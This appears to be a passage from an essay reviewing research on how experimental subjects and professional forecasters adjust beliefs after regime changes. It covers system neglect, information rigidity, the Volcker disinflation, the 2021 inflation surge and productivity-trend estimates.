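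Random errors could produce a similar pattern, because someone who should answer 97% has far more room to err downwards than upwards. Massey and Wu therefore ran a second experiment, with 32 students, in which very different series called for nearly the same answer. For example, the correct answer was 41% both for three red balls followed by three blue ones in a fairly stable, noisy system and for a mixed series in a less stable system with clearer signals. Subjects still tended to give higher probabilities when a striking series came from a stable, noisy system. The answers of 29 of the 32 students mostly fitted system neglect.

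In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the color of the next ball. This time they overreacted overall, changing their predictions 42% more often than the ideal observer. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for the ideal observer. In the most stable and noisy system, they first predicted blue when the probability of a switch was only 11% on average. An ideal observer who saw only blue balls from the start would have waited for seven of them before predicting blue.

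In the least stable system with the clearest signals, the probability averaged 90% when subjects first predicted blue, which makes them look much slower than they were. A single blue ball there takes the probability straight past 50%, so even an ideal observer would first predict blue at 75 to 78%. Some subjects evidently waited for a second ball.

People with the same bias can thus react too slowly in one task and too readily in another. Massey and Wu suggest that people who give probabilities start from the last number and adjust it too little, whereas a choice between red and blue can't be adjusted in small steps. If they are right, people may adjust more slowly in surveys that ask for probabilities than they would in their decisions.

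### Does practice help?

The subjects in these experiments kept moving between systems, so they had little chance to get used to any of them. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) kept each of 240 students in a single system for 20 series and told them after each series when the switch had come. System neglect was strongest in the first four series but persisted in the last four, when 40 of 48 comparisons between systems fitted the pattern. Students earned $11.05 on average, while an ideal observer would have earned $12.95 and someone who always answered 50% would have earned $8.00. In separate regressions for each system, earnings relative to the ideal observer's improved significantly in only three of the 12 systems, all with 90/10 bins.

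Li and colleagues explain this with a simple approximation to Bayes' rule, which adds a fixed number of points after each blue ball and makes another fixed adjustment after each red one. The best number to add is 5 when the system is most stable and its signals are noisiest, and 58 when it is least stable and its signals are clearest. A person who adds 25 points in both cases will overreact in the first and underreact in the second.

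The best rule for one series can be a bad rule for another. In one system with 75/25 bins, Li and colleagues took the rule that would have earned the most on a particular series and applied it to the others. The results ranged from a loss of 64 cents to a gain of 77 cents. Students saw 20 series in one sitting, but a forecaster of inflation or productivity may see only a handful of breaks in a career, and what they learn from one may be wrong for the next.

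### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, removed the possibility of a switch to see how people interpret a single piece of evidence. A computer chose one of two decks of cards with equal probability and drew a card. The 500 online subjects knew what each deck contained and stated the probability that the card came from each deck.

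Subjects moved too little from the initial 50% when the correct answer was above about 64%, and too far when it was below that. According to the fitted curve, a card that should have taken them to 90% took them to about 83%. A card that should have taken them to 51% took them to about 52%, as if it were twice as informative. Earlier researchers had missed the overreaction because they hadn't tested very weak signals. A survey of more than 500 experimental treatments included none with a signal weaker than 60%.

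Overreaction to weak signals matters mainly when they arrive in a steady stream, because an error of one percentage point is tiny. Even then, subjects who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards, which counteracts the overreaction. Underreaction to strong evidence is the larger error for any single signal. Subjects who did better on a short reasoning test made smaller errors in both directions.

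Augenblick and colleagues also looked for the pattern where people had money at stake. Nobody knows how informative each day's news is in a market, so they used a property of Bayesian beliefs, which is that on average beliefs should move only as much as uncertainty falls. They measured movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p). For a bettor who starts at 50% and ends up certain, uncertainty falls by 0.25, so movement should also average 0.25. A bettor who goes from 50% to 70%, back to 50% and then to 100% has a movement of 0.33. An average that high would indicate overreaction, though a single such path would not.

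Beliefs inferred from the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much when expiry was months away. In the last two weeks, when news was more informative, they moved too little or about the right amount. More than five million transactions in a sports-betting market showed broadly the same pattern. Market prices also reflect attitudes to risk, so this evidence is less direct than the card experiment, but the bias evidently also occurs when people have more than small sums at stake.

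### Forecasting a moving number

Professional forecasters usually estimate a number that changes, and rarely choose between two known bins. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, gave subjects series of demand figures that combined temporary noise with permanent changes in the level. The formula that Edge and colleagues used for productivity also gives the best gain here. Subjects overreacted to their errors in stable series and underreacted in unstable ones, and the bias reduced their accuracy more in the stable series.

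Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, organized a repeat of the two most extreme conditions with students at two universities:

| Series | Best gain | Original subjects | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The level never changes | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Typical change in the level is four times the noise | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The result held at both universities. But the extreme conditions also make it more likely, since a subject can hardly underreact when the best gain is 0, or overreact much when it is 0.94. Carelessness might explain part of the pattern, but probably not a gain of 0.39 in a series whose level never changes.

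A constant gain is best only if the level drifts. If it mostly stays put and occasionally jumps, the gain should be low in quiet periods and high just after a jump. *Functional brain network reconfiguration during learning in a dynamic environment* gives a rule for a task in which subjects position a bucket to catch falling bags:

gain = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

*Functional brain network reconfiguration* defines Ω as the probability that the level has just jumped and τ as the forecaster's relative uncertainty about the level. Suppose bags can land anywhere from 0 to 300, misses have a standard deviation of 20 when there is no jump, the chance of a jump is 10% and τ is 0.1. The best gain is then 0.13 after a miss of 20, 0.21 after a miss of 40, 0.66 after a miss of 60 and 0.98 after a miss of 80.

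People behave somewhat like this. Nassar (2012), in *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference*, a dissertation on prediction tasks of this kind, found that subjects raised their gain after unexpectedly large errors and lowered it only slowly after a jump, which is reasonable because they had seen little data from the new regime. So people can adapt quickly when a break produces a large error, but a gradual break may never produce one.

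Pei (2025), in *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?*, examined what makes people change their gain, using 41,490 predictions by 801 students in 18 experiments. Two errors in a row with the same sign suggest that the gain is too low, and two with opposite signs suggest that it is too high. One type of forecaster adjusts the gain after every such pair. Another does so only if the latest error is larger than expected, which takes less effort. The second description fitted the students better in all 18 experiments.

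This habit could make a gradual break very hard to catch. Without noise, the forecaster in the previous section whose estimate stayed about 1.5 points behind a rising trend would miss by about 1.7 points every year. If that forecaster considers errors of up to 2 points normal, they never raise the gain.

Pei applied the same test to the SPF and found no evidence of this habit for most variables. For a third of them, professionals seemed to adjust their gain after small errors too. But for 10 of the 21 variables, they did the opposite of what the students' rule predicts, for example raising their gain after errors of opposite signs. Pei thinks they may be using more sophisticated methods than any of the rules tested. SPF respondents have computer models and expertise, while the students had to make 50 forecasts in two hours. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that professionals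 learn as students do, although it is not an experiment on experts, since nobody controlled the data they saw.

### From the laboratory to professional forecasts

Li and colleagues point out that the students also got immediate, clear feedback, whereas feedback outside the laboratory tends to be late and ambiguous. But the students had only small sums at stake and no career invested in the old regime. Massey and Wu suspect that such interests matter, and that a retailer with physical shops would be slower than an online competitor to accept that shopping had changed.

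System neglect also predicts overreaction in some of the cases with the longest lags. Productivity figures are noisy and their trend seldom changes much, and students overreact under those conditions. With a gain of 0.39, a forecaster would halve an error about the productivity trend in 1.4 years, compared with 5.7 years with the gain Edge and colleagues mainly use. If professionals take a decade to accept a new trend, system neglect is probably not the reason.

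A likelier reason is that Massey and Wu's subjects knew that a break might come, how likely it was and what the new regime would look like. Professionals have to estimate all of this, and their estimates strongly affect how fast they adjust. Suppose two forecasters watch balls drawn from 75/25 bins, and one believes the chance of a switch before each draw is 2% while the other believes it is 20%. If both apply Bayes' rule correctly, then after two blue balls the first puts the probability that a switch has happened at 20% and the second puts it at 78%.

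## Monetary regime changes and the surveys of professional forecasters

Professional forecasters usually adjust to economic news within months, but after the Federal Reserve set out in 1979 to end high inflation, they overpredicted inflation for years.

### How quickly forecasters absorb ordinary news

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, estimated the normal speed by testing whether revisions predict later errors. They fitted the equation

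outcome − forecast = c + β × revision + noise

where c is a constant and β equals (1−G)/G, with G again the share of the distance that the average forecast covers. The information rigidity is 1−G. For SPF inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, β is 1.23, so G is 0.45 and the rigidity is 0.55. When forecasters raised their average forecast by one point, inflation tended to exceed the new forecast by a further 1.23 points. If forecasters update fully but only now and then, this rigidity means that they update every six to seven months.

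The estimate's standard error is 0.50, so G could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. Another reason for caution is that Frydman and Tabor find the link between revisions and errors comes mostly from the 1970s. But 1970s inflation can't be the whole explanation, because Coibion and Gorodnichenko also find rigidity, with G about 0.6, when they pool 13 variables from 1981 onwards. Forecasts from twelve countries give a similar average, with β ranging from 0.3 in Canada to almost 1 in Spain.

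A forecaster who knew the right number but disliked changing a published forecast would produce the same pattern. Coibion and Gorodnichenko checked this with the Livingston Survey, which covers several types of economist, and found that academics' forecasts were less rigid than commercial banks'. They argue that academics forecast entirely for the public and should care more about their reputations, so reputation is probably not the main cause of the rigidity. That assumption is debatable, but they also find rigidity in consumers' forecasts and in expectations inferred from market prices, where reputation should hardly matter.

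Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008) measured the delay more directly in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, an early version of their 2012 paper. They identified shocks to technology, oil prices and monetary policy, and tracked the errors in inflation forecasts after each one. They divided each error by the inflation rate and measured how fast this ratio shrank, starting a year after the shock, when the first forecasts made after it could be checked. The ratio's half-life was between six months and a year, and the errors eventually disappeared. Professional forecasters adjusted no faster than consumers.

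The evidence is clear for technology and oil shocks, but after monetary policy shocks the errors were too small to distinguish reliably from zero, probably because these shocks explain less than 5% of the variation in inflation. Coibion and Gorodnichenko also focused on monetary shocks after 1984 because they considered the measure too noisy for 1979–82. Their half-life estimate therefore describes how forecasters react to surprises within a regime and excludes the biggest regime change in the SPF's history.

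Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that expectations react too little to a shock at first and overshoot later, so a forecaster who has caught up after a year may soon be wrong in the other direction.

#### How often forecasters revise

In *Information Rigidity in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Sheng and Wallen found a much shorter delay of two to three months. They used Consensus Forecasts, a monthly survey of about 30 forecasters in each of the G7 countries, from 1990 to 2012. They counted how many forecasters revised their growth or inflation forecasts each month. They ignored revisions smaller than 5% of the variable's average size over the previous five years, because forecasters sometimes make tiny changes so that clients will think a forecast is new.

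When Sheng and Wallen used only half-yearly observations from the same survey instead of monthly ones, the apparent delay grew by about five months. Forecasts collected twice a year don't show revisions made in between.

But how often people revise doesn't show whether they revise enough. A forecaster who lowers an inflation forecast from 8% to 7.5% and then to 7%, while inflation is on its way to 4%, counts as attentive both times. The estimate of two to three months is therefore the time between meaningful revisions, which can be far shorter than the time forecasts take to become accurate.

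Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, examined 188,639 forecasts of GDP growth in 36 countries. They tested whether one three-month revision predicted the next, since forecasters who used all the news at once would not revise in predictable steps. This test doesn't need the actual growth figures, so later changes to the official data can't affect it. They found that average forecasts were substantially more rigid than individual ones. Many governments and companies rely on the consensus, so they may get a forecast that responds to news more slowly than most of its contributors do.

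### Faster adjustment after large shocks

Forecasters pay more attention when something dramatic happens. In August 2001, the consensus forecast was for US output in the first quarter of 2002 to be about 2% higher than a year earlier. In a special survey in October, after the September 11 attacks, forecasters expected it to be 0.5% lower. Coibion and Gorodnichenko find that the usual rigidity vanished in the three quarters after the attacks. If anything, US forecasters overreacted, and by February 2002 they had substantially raised their growth forecasts again.

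Recessions reduce rigidity more slowly. It is still fairly high when a recession starts, and takes a year or two to fall so far that Coibion and Gorodnichenko can no longer detect it. Forecasters may take months to recognise a recession, whereas everyone knew about the attacks on the day. Sheng and Wallen likewise find that forecasters in all the G7 countries revised their forecasts more often during the 2008–09 recession, as German forecasters had around reunification in 1990.

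Calm periods seem to make forecasters slower to update. Rigidity in the SPF fell during the turbulent 1970s, reached its lowest level around 1983–84 and then rose for decades as the economy became more stable. Coibion and Gorodnichenko suggest that people had less reason to follow the economy closely, which left them less prepared for the next large shock. Sheng and Wallen found that long-time participants in the survey revised their forecasts less often than newcomers, perhaps because their views were more ingrained.

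If large shocks speed up learning, forecasters should have adjusted quickly when the Federal Reserve moved aggressively to reduce inflation. Interest rates rose to 20%, and the new policy was front-page news.

### The Volcker disinflation

Paul Volcker, the new chairman of the Federal Reserve, announced a change of policy in October 1979. He wanted people to see it as a decisive break with the policies that had let inflation reach double digits. Erceg and Levin (2000), in *Imperfect Credibility and Inflation Persistence*, describe what followed.

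By April 1980 the Federal Reserve had raised its main interest rate, the federal funds rate, by about 6 percentage points. The rate had never risen so much so quickly. In March the government also imposed extensive controls on credit. In the second quarter, output shrank at an annual rate of almost 9%, the steepest quarterly fall since the Second World War.

The Federal Reserve became alarmed and quickly cut rates. By the middle of 1980, short-term rates were slightly below where they had been before the announcement. Inflation and forecasts of it had both kept rising for nine months after October 1979. Anyone who had believed Volcker and predicted a rapid fall in inflation would have been less accurate than colleagues who ignored him.

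In late 1980 the Federal Reserve tightened again. The federal funds rate reached 20% by early 1981, about 10 points above inflation, and the Federal Reserve kept it far above inflation until mid-1982. Inflation, measured by the GDP price index, fell from a peak of 10% in late 1980 to around 4% by mid-1983. The recession during this period was the worst since World War II.

This time forecasters responded early. Their expectations for inflation over the year ahead began to fall in late 1980, a few months before inflation did, and stayed below current inflation throughout 1981. They were anticipating a decline rather than just extending the latest figures, but they underestimated how far and how fast inflation would fall. From 1981 to 1985 their forecasts were too high by more than 1.5 percentage points on average.

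Long-run expectations moved even more slowly than the one-year forecasts in two surveys that Erceg and Levin plot, one about inflation over the next ten years and the other about inflation five to ten years ahead. Long-term interest rates also jumped in 1983, when inflation was already down to around 4%. The economist Marvin Goodfriend interpreted the jump as a sign that investors still doubted the Federal Reserve's resolve.

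#### Were forecasters right to doubt?

Erceg and Levin think the doubts were reasonable. The Federal Reserve had tolerated rising inflation during the 1970s and had just abandoned one attempt to stop it. As the recession deepened in 1982, pressure from Congress made a second retreat more plausible. The Federal Reserve had also not announced an inflation target, so the further inflation fell, the harder it became to tell where Volcker meant to stop.

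Erceg and Levin built a model of the economy to find out what such doubts could explain. People in the model can infer the central bank's current inflation target from interest rates. They can't tell whether that target will last, so they estimate the long-run target by the learning rule described earlier. Erceg and Levin chose a gain of 0.13 per quarter because it best reproduced the SPF's inflation forecasts between late 1980 and late 1985.

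With that gain, people absorb 43% of a lasting change within a year and half of it in about 15 months. If the central bank lowers its target from 10% to 4% in one step, inflation in the model falls half of the way in a year and three quarters of the way in two. If everyone knew about the new target and believed in it, inflation would reach 4% within a year. Slow learning also makes disinflation reduce output. For each percentage point that inflation falls, the model economy loses 1.6% of a year's potential output, close to the 1.7% that Erceg and Levin estimate for the actual episode.

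The model fits the forecast errors less well. With a constant gain, the errors should shrink steadily, but the actual errors hardly shrank for several years. In early 1984 forecasters still expected inflation of around 5%, nearly 2 percentage points too high. The model's errors were smaller than the forecasters' in every quarter except the first.

Fear that the old regime would return could explain this, since such errors need not shrink while the fear lasts. But the fear would have had to be very strong. If forecasters in early 1984 expected 3% inflation if the Federal Reserve held firm and 10% if it gave in, a forecast of 5% implies a 29% chance that it would give in within the year. The implied chance would be even higher in practice, because inflation would probably not have reached 10% so soon. A more likely explanation is that some forecasters feared the Federal Reserve would give in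 while others thought it would accept 5% inflation. Both beliefs were defensible in 1981 but much less so three years later.

Erceg and Levin also found large, long-lasting errors in the inflation forecasts that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made for Britain and Canada. Britain adopted an aggressive policy against inflation in 1981, and inflation dropped from a peak of 20% in mid-1980 to around 5% by mid-1983. Canada also tightened monetary policy in 1981 and brought inflation down from double digits to 3–4% by late 1983. The errors in the OECD's forecasts make it less likely that something peculiar to Volcker or to the SPF's respondents caused the American errors. But the three disinflations happened at almost the same time, so they are not three independent tests.

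It is hard to establish when the American lag ended. Measured from the second tightening in late 1980, it lasted at least until the mid-1980s. The bias that Croushore found in the 1990s could mean that some doubt remained for well over a decade, although data revisions may explain part of that bias.

### Regimes with an announced target

Several countries later announced the inflation rate they were aiming for. The Bank of Canada adopted a target in February 1991, the Bank of England in October 1992 and the Swedish central bank in January 1993. Spain followed in 1995 and Norway in 2001. When a central bank has a public target, forecasters know what inflation rate it wants, although they may still doubt that it will succeed.

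Forecasters who believe in an inflation target should pay less attention to each new inflation figure, because they expect the central bank to correct any deviation. Coibion and Gorodnichenko therefore tested whether rigidity increased after countries adopted targets. Their measure of rigidity, the coefficient β, rose by only about 0.1, and the increase was not significant at the 5% level under any of their definitions of a targeting country.

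These were mostly stable economies, and the test used fairly short-term forecasts. Targets may matter more for long-term forecasts, which had been the slowest to adjust in the 1980s. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite research by Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson, who inferred long-run inflation expectations from bond prices. Domestic economic news moved these expectations in the United States, which had no target at the time, and in Britain before it adopted one, but not in Britain or Sweden once they had targets.

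Neither result measures how many months forecasters needed to accept a new target. Even quick acceptance in Canada or Britain would not prove that an announcement could have made Volcker's disinflation less difficult, because inflation in both countries had already fallen most of the way during the 1980s. The best evidence for a large effect is still Erceg and Levin's simulation, in which people believe the target from the first day, whereas real central banks have to earn that belief.

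Clear communication may also help in smaller ways. In Sheng and Wallen's data, forecasters revised more often in countries and years with more transparent central banks. This evidence is weak because the transparency scores cover only 1999 to 2009 and barely change from year to year.

A central bank's promise about interest rates is easier to believe than one about inflation, because the bank sets short-term rates itself. That may help explain why SPF forecasters took the Federal Reserve's promise of near-zero rates into account from 2012 to 2015, unlike Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson's simulated forecasters, who relied only on past rates.

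#### When forecasters trust the target too much

The Federal Reserve announced a 2% inflation target in January 2012. Its policymakers publish quarterly projections of core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices. From 2011 to 2019 they kept predicting that core inflation would return to 2% within a couple of years, but it mostly stayed between 1% and 2%.

Gourio and Sarma calculate that before the pandemic, policymakers' inflation projections for the following year missed by only 0.28 points on average. But the same error recurred for years, because policymakers kept projecting that inflation would return to the target and it did not. Unlike forecasters in the early 1980s, who had trusted a new policy too little, these policymakers may have trusted an established one a little too much, and the consequences were much larger in 2021.

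### The inflation surge of 2021

In December 2020 the median policymaker at the Federal Reserve expected core inflation of 1.8% in 2021 and 1.9% in 2022. Actual core inflation was 4.5% and 4.7%. A year later, with inflation already far above target, the median projection was 2.7% for 2022 and 2.3% for 2023. Actual core inflation was 4.7% and 3.1%.

Between the two Decembers, policymakers raised their projection for 2022 by 0.8 points, but they needed to raise it by 2.8 to be accurate. After a year of surprising data, they had corrected 29% of the error. Slow learning should not be blamed for all of the remaining error, because nobody could have taken account of the war that Russia began in Ukraine in February 2022.

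Professional forecasters did no better than the Federal Reserve's policymakers. In late 2021, the median forecast for 2022 core inflation was 2.3% in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and 2.5% among the large banks and brokers that trade directly with the New York Fed. Both surveys came shortly before the policymakers' meeting, which probably explains part of the gap between their forecasts and the policymakers' projections. Gourio and Sarma show that the three groups' forecasts moved almost together from 2019 to 2024, so an official checking the Federal Reserve's projections against these surveys would have found little disagreement.

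Households began to expect higher inflation as soon as the pandemic started in early 2020, while professionals lowered their forecasts. The table shows the average absolute error, in percentage points, of forecasts made about a year ahead.

| Forecasters | Inflation measure | Before the pandemic | Forecasts made from spring 2020 to the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve policymakers | Core | 0.28 | 1.39 |
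| SPF | Core | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| Blue Chip (professionals) | Consumer prices | 0.70 | 2.57 |
| Households, University of Michigan survey | Consumer prices | 1.22 | 2.18 |
| Households, New York Fed survey | Consumer prices | 1.83 | 2.55 |

The first two rows are not comparable with the others because they cover consumer prices, which include food and energy and fluctuate more. Among the last three, professionals were clearly the best before the pandemic and the worst by a small margin afterwards.

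Households had always expected more inflation than professionals, so they were bound to look better once inflation rose. To test whether this explained their advantage, Gourio and Sarma subtracted each group's average pre-pandemic error from its later forecasts. This raised the professionals' average miss to 3.01 points, against about 2.5 for both groups of households. The households' advantage grew because their old bias had also made them look worse when inflation was falling.

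Households may also have just assumed that inflation would stay where it was. Expectations in the New York Fed's survey followed actual inflation with a delay of exactly one year, which is what that assumption would produce. But the assumption can't explain why their expectations rose in early 2020, before inflation did. It also doesn't fit the Michigan survey, where households expected inflation to fall, but more slowly than professionals did.

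Household expectations are still not a reliable warning of higher inflation. Professionals had the smallest average error over 2013 to 2023 as a whole. In 2025 household expectations rose sharply again although inflation had barely moved, and Gourio and Sarma thought consumers might well be too pessimistic that time.

#### When the errors ended

Policymakers' projections came back into line with inflation in December 2022, a little less than two years after the surge began. Households remained more accurate than professionals until early to mid-2023. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts for many countries followed a similar course. In *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, Koch and Noureldin (2023) examined the Fund's forecasts from early 2021 to the third quarter of 2022. They found that the bias grew and then subsided, and that forecasters had revised too cautiously as news came in.

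Some useful information was available in advance. In advanced economies, the errors for 2021 tended to be larger where governments had announced more pandemic spending in 2020. Koch and Noureldin warn that this result depends on a few large economies. Other factors that help explain the errors in hindsight are a stronger recovery than expected, strained supply chains, a shift in spending from services to goods, and a shortage of workers.

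#### A break or a long shock?

Core inflation fell from 4.7% in 2022 to 3.1% in 2023, so the surge looks more like a long shock than a lasting shift to a higher level. Forecasters correctly expected inflation to fall but misjudged when, so their confidence in the monetary regime was better founded than it seemed in 2022.

It was still a serious mistake. A forecaster who had decided in December 2021 that a break had occurred, and predicted 4.5% inflation for both 2022 and 2023, would have been 0.2 points too low for 2022 and 1.4 points too high for 2023. The median policymaker's projections were too low by 2.0 and 0.8 points. The forecaster would have been wrong about the nature of the change but more accurate overall than the median policymaker, though less accurate for 2023.

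A long shock can also cause repeated errors even when forecasters learn quickly. If supply problems, a labor shortage and a war push inflation up one after another, a forecaster who responds perfectly to each will still forecast too low every time. The caution that Koch and Noureldin detected suggests that successive shocks don't fully explain the errors in 2021, but it would be a mistake to attribute the entire two years of errors to slow recalibration.

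### Months for shocks, years for regimes?

The studies measure different things. Converting all their results into half-lives removes some of the apparent contrast between the months forecasters need to absorb a shock and the years they need to accept a new regime. This conversion makes the simplifying assumption that forecasters close the same share of the remaining gap in each period.

| Evidence | Implied half-life |
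|---|---|
| How often G7 forecasters revise (Sheng and Wallen) | 1 to 2 months |
| Revisions and errors in SPF inflation forecasts (Coibion and Gorodnichenko) | 3 to 4 months |
| Inflation forecast errors after particular shocks (Coibion and Gorodnichenko) | 6 to 12 months |
| Beliefs about the Federal Reserve's aim, 1980–85 (Erceg and Levin) | 15 months |

Estimates of how quickly forecasters adjust to ordinary news differ by a factor of about ten. Learning about Volcker's policy was not dramatically slower than the slowest of these estimates.

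The size of the change explains more of the contrast. With a half-life of 15 months, an error of 1 point falls to half a point in 15 months, but an error of 6 points, the size of the fall in inflation under Volcker, takes about four and a half years to reach half a point. Even with a half-life of 12 months, it would take more than three and a half years. Forecasters can therefore learn at a fairly normal speed and still be noticeably wrong for years after a large break.

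But this can't explain why the errors stopped shrinking. If beliefs had started 6 points too high in late 1980 and the error had shrunk with a half-life of 12 months, they would have been about 0.6 points too high by early 1984, or 1 point with Erceg and Levin's half-life of 15 months. The actual forecast error was nearly 2 points.

Around 1983–84, Coibion and Gorodnichenko's measure of rigidity was at its lowest. By that measure, forecasters were unusually responsive to news while they were still badly wrong about inflation. This is possible because the measure combines forecasts of several variables each quarter, so fast learning about output or unemployment can hide slow learning about inflation. The measure also detects only errors that are related to revisions. If forecasts are 2 points too high every quarter, however much forecasters have just revised them, the constant c captures the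 whole error, and both β and the measured rigidity are zero.

Low rigidity can therefore coexist with a large, steady bias, so testing whether forecasters have accepted a new regime requires checking their average error separately. That takes years of data because year-ahead forecasts cover overlapping periods. The years 1981 to 1985 provide only about five separate tests of whether forecasters had understood Volcker's policy.

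## Productivity growth and energy technology

Forecasts of average productivity growth over the next ten years get only one separate test a decade, and statisticians may still be revising the growth figures long afterwards. Solar power forecasts should be much easier to check, because analysts can count the panels installed each year fairly accurately within months. Yet the best-known official projections were too low for well over a decade.

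### The American slowdown and revival

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, by about 1.5% in the 1970s and by nearly 3% again from the late 1990s. Edge and colleagues collected the estimates of trend growth that forecasters published during both shifts.

For the 1970s, the only fairly consistent source is the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the president. It put trend growth at 2.8% in early 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. If the slowdown began around 1973, the CEA made almost a third of the cut within about a year and the rest over the next five. Academic economists did not begin to agree that there had been a slowdown until the late 1970s.

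The table shows three sets of estimates for the 1990s. It also shows what the simple updating rule would have produced with an annual gain of 0.115, first using the figures available at the time and then using those available in 2004. All numbers are percentages per year.

| Early in | CBO | CEA | SPF | Rule, figures of the time | Rule, revised figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
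| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Economists now usually date the revival to the mid-1990s, but the CBO's estimate fell between 1995 and 1997 and did not reach 2.3% until 2000. Individual economists were no quicker. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, put the trend at 1.1% in 1997, in line with the average of the previous 23 years. Robert Gordon, a leading productivity researcher, raised his estimate from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

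Noise explains part of the delay. The typical yearly fluctuation in productivity growth is about as large as the shifts, so one or two good years are little evidence of a shift. Even with half a century of data, a standard test for a single break in this series gives a p-value of about 10%, which most economists would consider weak evidence.

Early official figures also understated the revival. In January 1997 they showed productivity growth of 0.2% for 1995 and 0.7% for 1996, which looked like a slowdown. Two years later, the figure for 1996 was 2.5%. In late 1999, government statisticians changed how they measured output, which raised GDP growth by 0.4 points a year for 1987–94 and by 0.2 points for 1995–98. Because the change raised growth more in the earlier years, it was not evidence of a revival, but it still pushed up estimates of the trend. SPF respondents said the change had raised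 their long-run growth forecasts by about 0.2 points on average. Their estimate of productivity growth rose by 0.7 points between early 1999 and early 2000.

With the revised figures, the rule would have put the trend at 1.7% in 1997 instead of 1.0%, but the estimate would have risen by only 0.3 points over the next four years. With better data, forecasters would have avoided their pessimism in 1997 and most of the sudden jump in 2000.

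#### How well the rule fits

The rule uses only past productivity growth, yet its estimate rises and falls with the SPF's, including the dips in 1997 and 2002. A gain of about 0.10 fits the SPF best. With a gain of 0.22, the estimate would have risen by 1.7 points between 1995 and 2004, while the published estimates rose by about one point. Ten yearly observations are too few to estimate the gain much more precisely.

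The rule matches the CEA's estimates less closely in the 1970s. In early 1974 the rule's estimate was slightly higher than in 1970, but the CEA had already cut its own by 0.4 points. By 1979 the CEA had cut its estimate by 1.3 points, while the rule's had fallen by 0.9. So the CEA recognised the slowdown somewhat faster than the rule implied.

Edge and colleagues judge the rule on these two shifts, but their appendix also covers the years in between, when the rule does much worse. From 1983 to 1991 the CEA forecast productivity growth of 1.8 to 2.1% a year, while the rule gave 1.0 to 1.6%, about 0.7 percentage points lower on average. After accepting the slowdown in 1979, the CEA spent the next decade predicting a partial recovery that the data didn't yet support. Some of the gap may reflect an ordinary rebound after the recession of 1981–82, since these forecasts covered six to nine years.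 The CEA also works for a president who benefits from optimistic budget projections.

Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, recognised the 1990s productivity revival unusually early. Transcripts of the Fed's 1996 meetings show him arguing that the official productivity figures were too low. Those figures implied that productivity had been falling for years in many service industries, which was hard to reconcile with healthy profits and heavy investment in computers. Because he used evidence from outside the productivity series, the noise in that series mattered less.

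### Waiting for growth to return

The revival lasted about a decade. Many economists date the slowdown to around 2005, and US productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Yet the long-term consensus forecast for US economic growth rose from about 2.4% in 1998 to 2.7% in 2008, according to *The Growth Forecast Puzzle* by Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara.

Federal Reserve policymakers then took years to lower their estimates. In January 2009, most of them expected the economy to grow by 2.5 to 2.7% a year in the long run. The median estimate did not fall to 1.8% until September 2016, although slower workforce growth accounts for some of that decline.

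Kose and colleagues also found that forecasts of global growth made ten years ahead were too high for every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. These forecasts were made between 1998 and 2008, so hardly any of them could have taken the financial crisis into account. Revisions to long-term forecasts are better evidence of how forecasters reacted to the crisis. Between 2007 and 2018, forecasters cut their long-term growth forecasts for 38 countries by an average of 1.4 percentage points, in many steps. In 2010 they expected the world economy to grow by 3.3% in 2020, and by 2018 their long-term forecast for global growth was 2.5%.

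#### The British forecasts

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the British government's official forecasts since 2010, after the financial crisis. For years it expected productivity growth to return to nearly its old rate of about 2%. *Trend setters*, a paper from the Resolution Foundation think tank, describes the OBR as repeatedly disappointed. The OBR made its largest cut in November 2017, when it lowered its medium-term assumption by 0.6 percentage points, to about 1.2%.

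The OBR had announced that cut in advance. In its October 2017 assessment of its forecast accuracy, which the law requires every year, it said it would lower its productivity forecast substantially. It reasoned that explanations based on temporary effects of the crisis became less convincing the longer the weakness lasted.

The OBR lowered its estimate more slowly than the simple rule would have. Suppose a forecaster started with an estimate of 2% in 2010 and then saw growth of 0.4% every year, roughly the average that British statistics later showed. With a gain of 0.115, the estimate would have fallen to about 1.4% after four years and 1.1% after seven. The OBR's estimate was still about 1.8% shortly before the 2017 cut. American forecasters in the late 1990s adjusted their estimates about as fast as the rule or faster.

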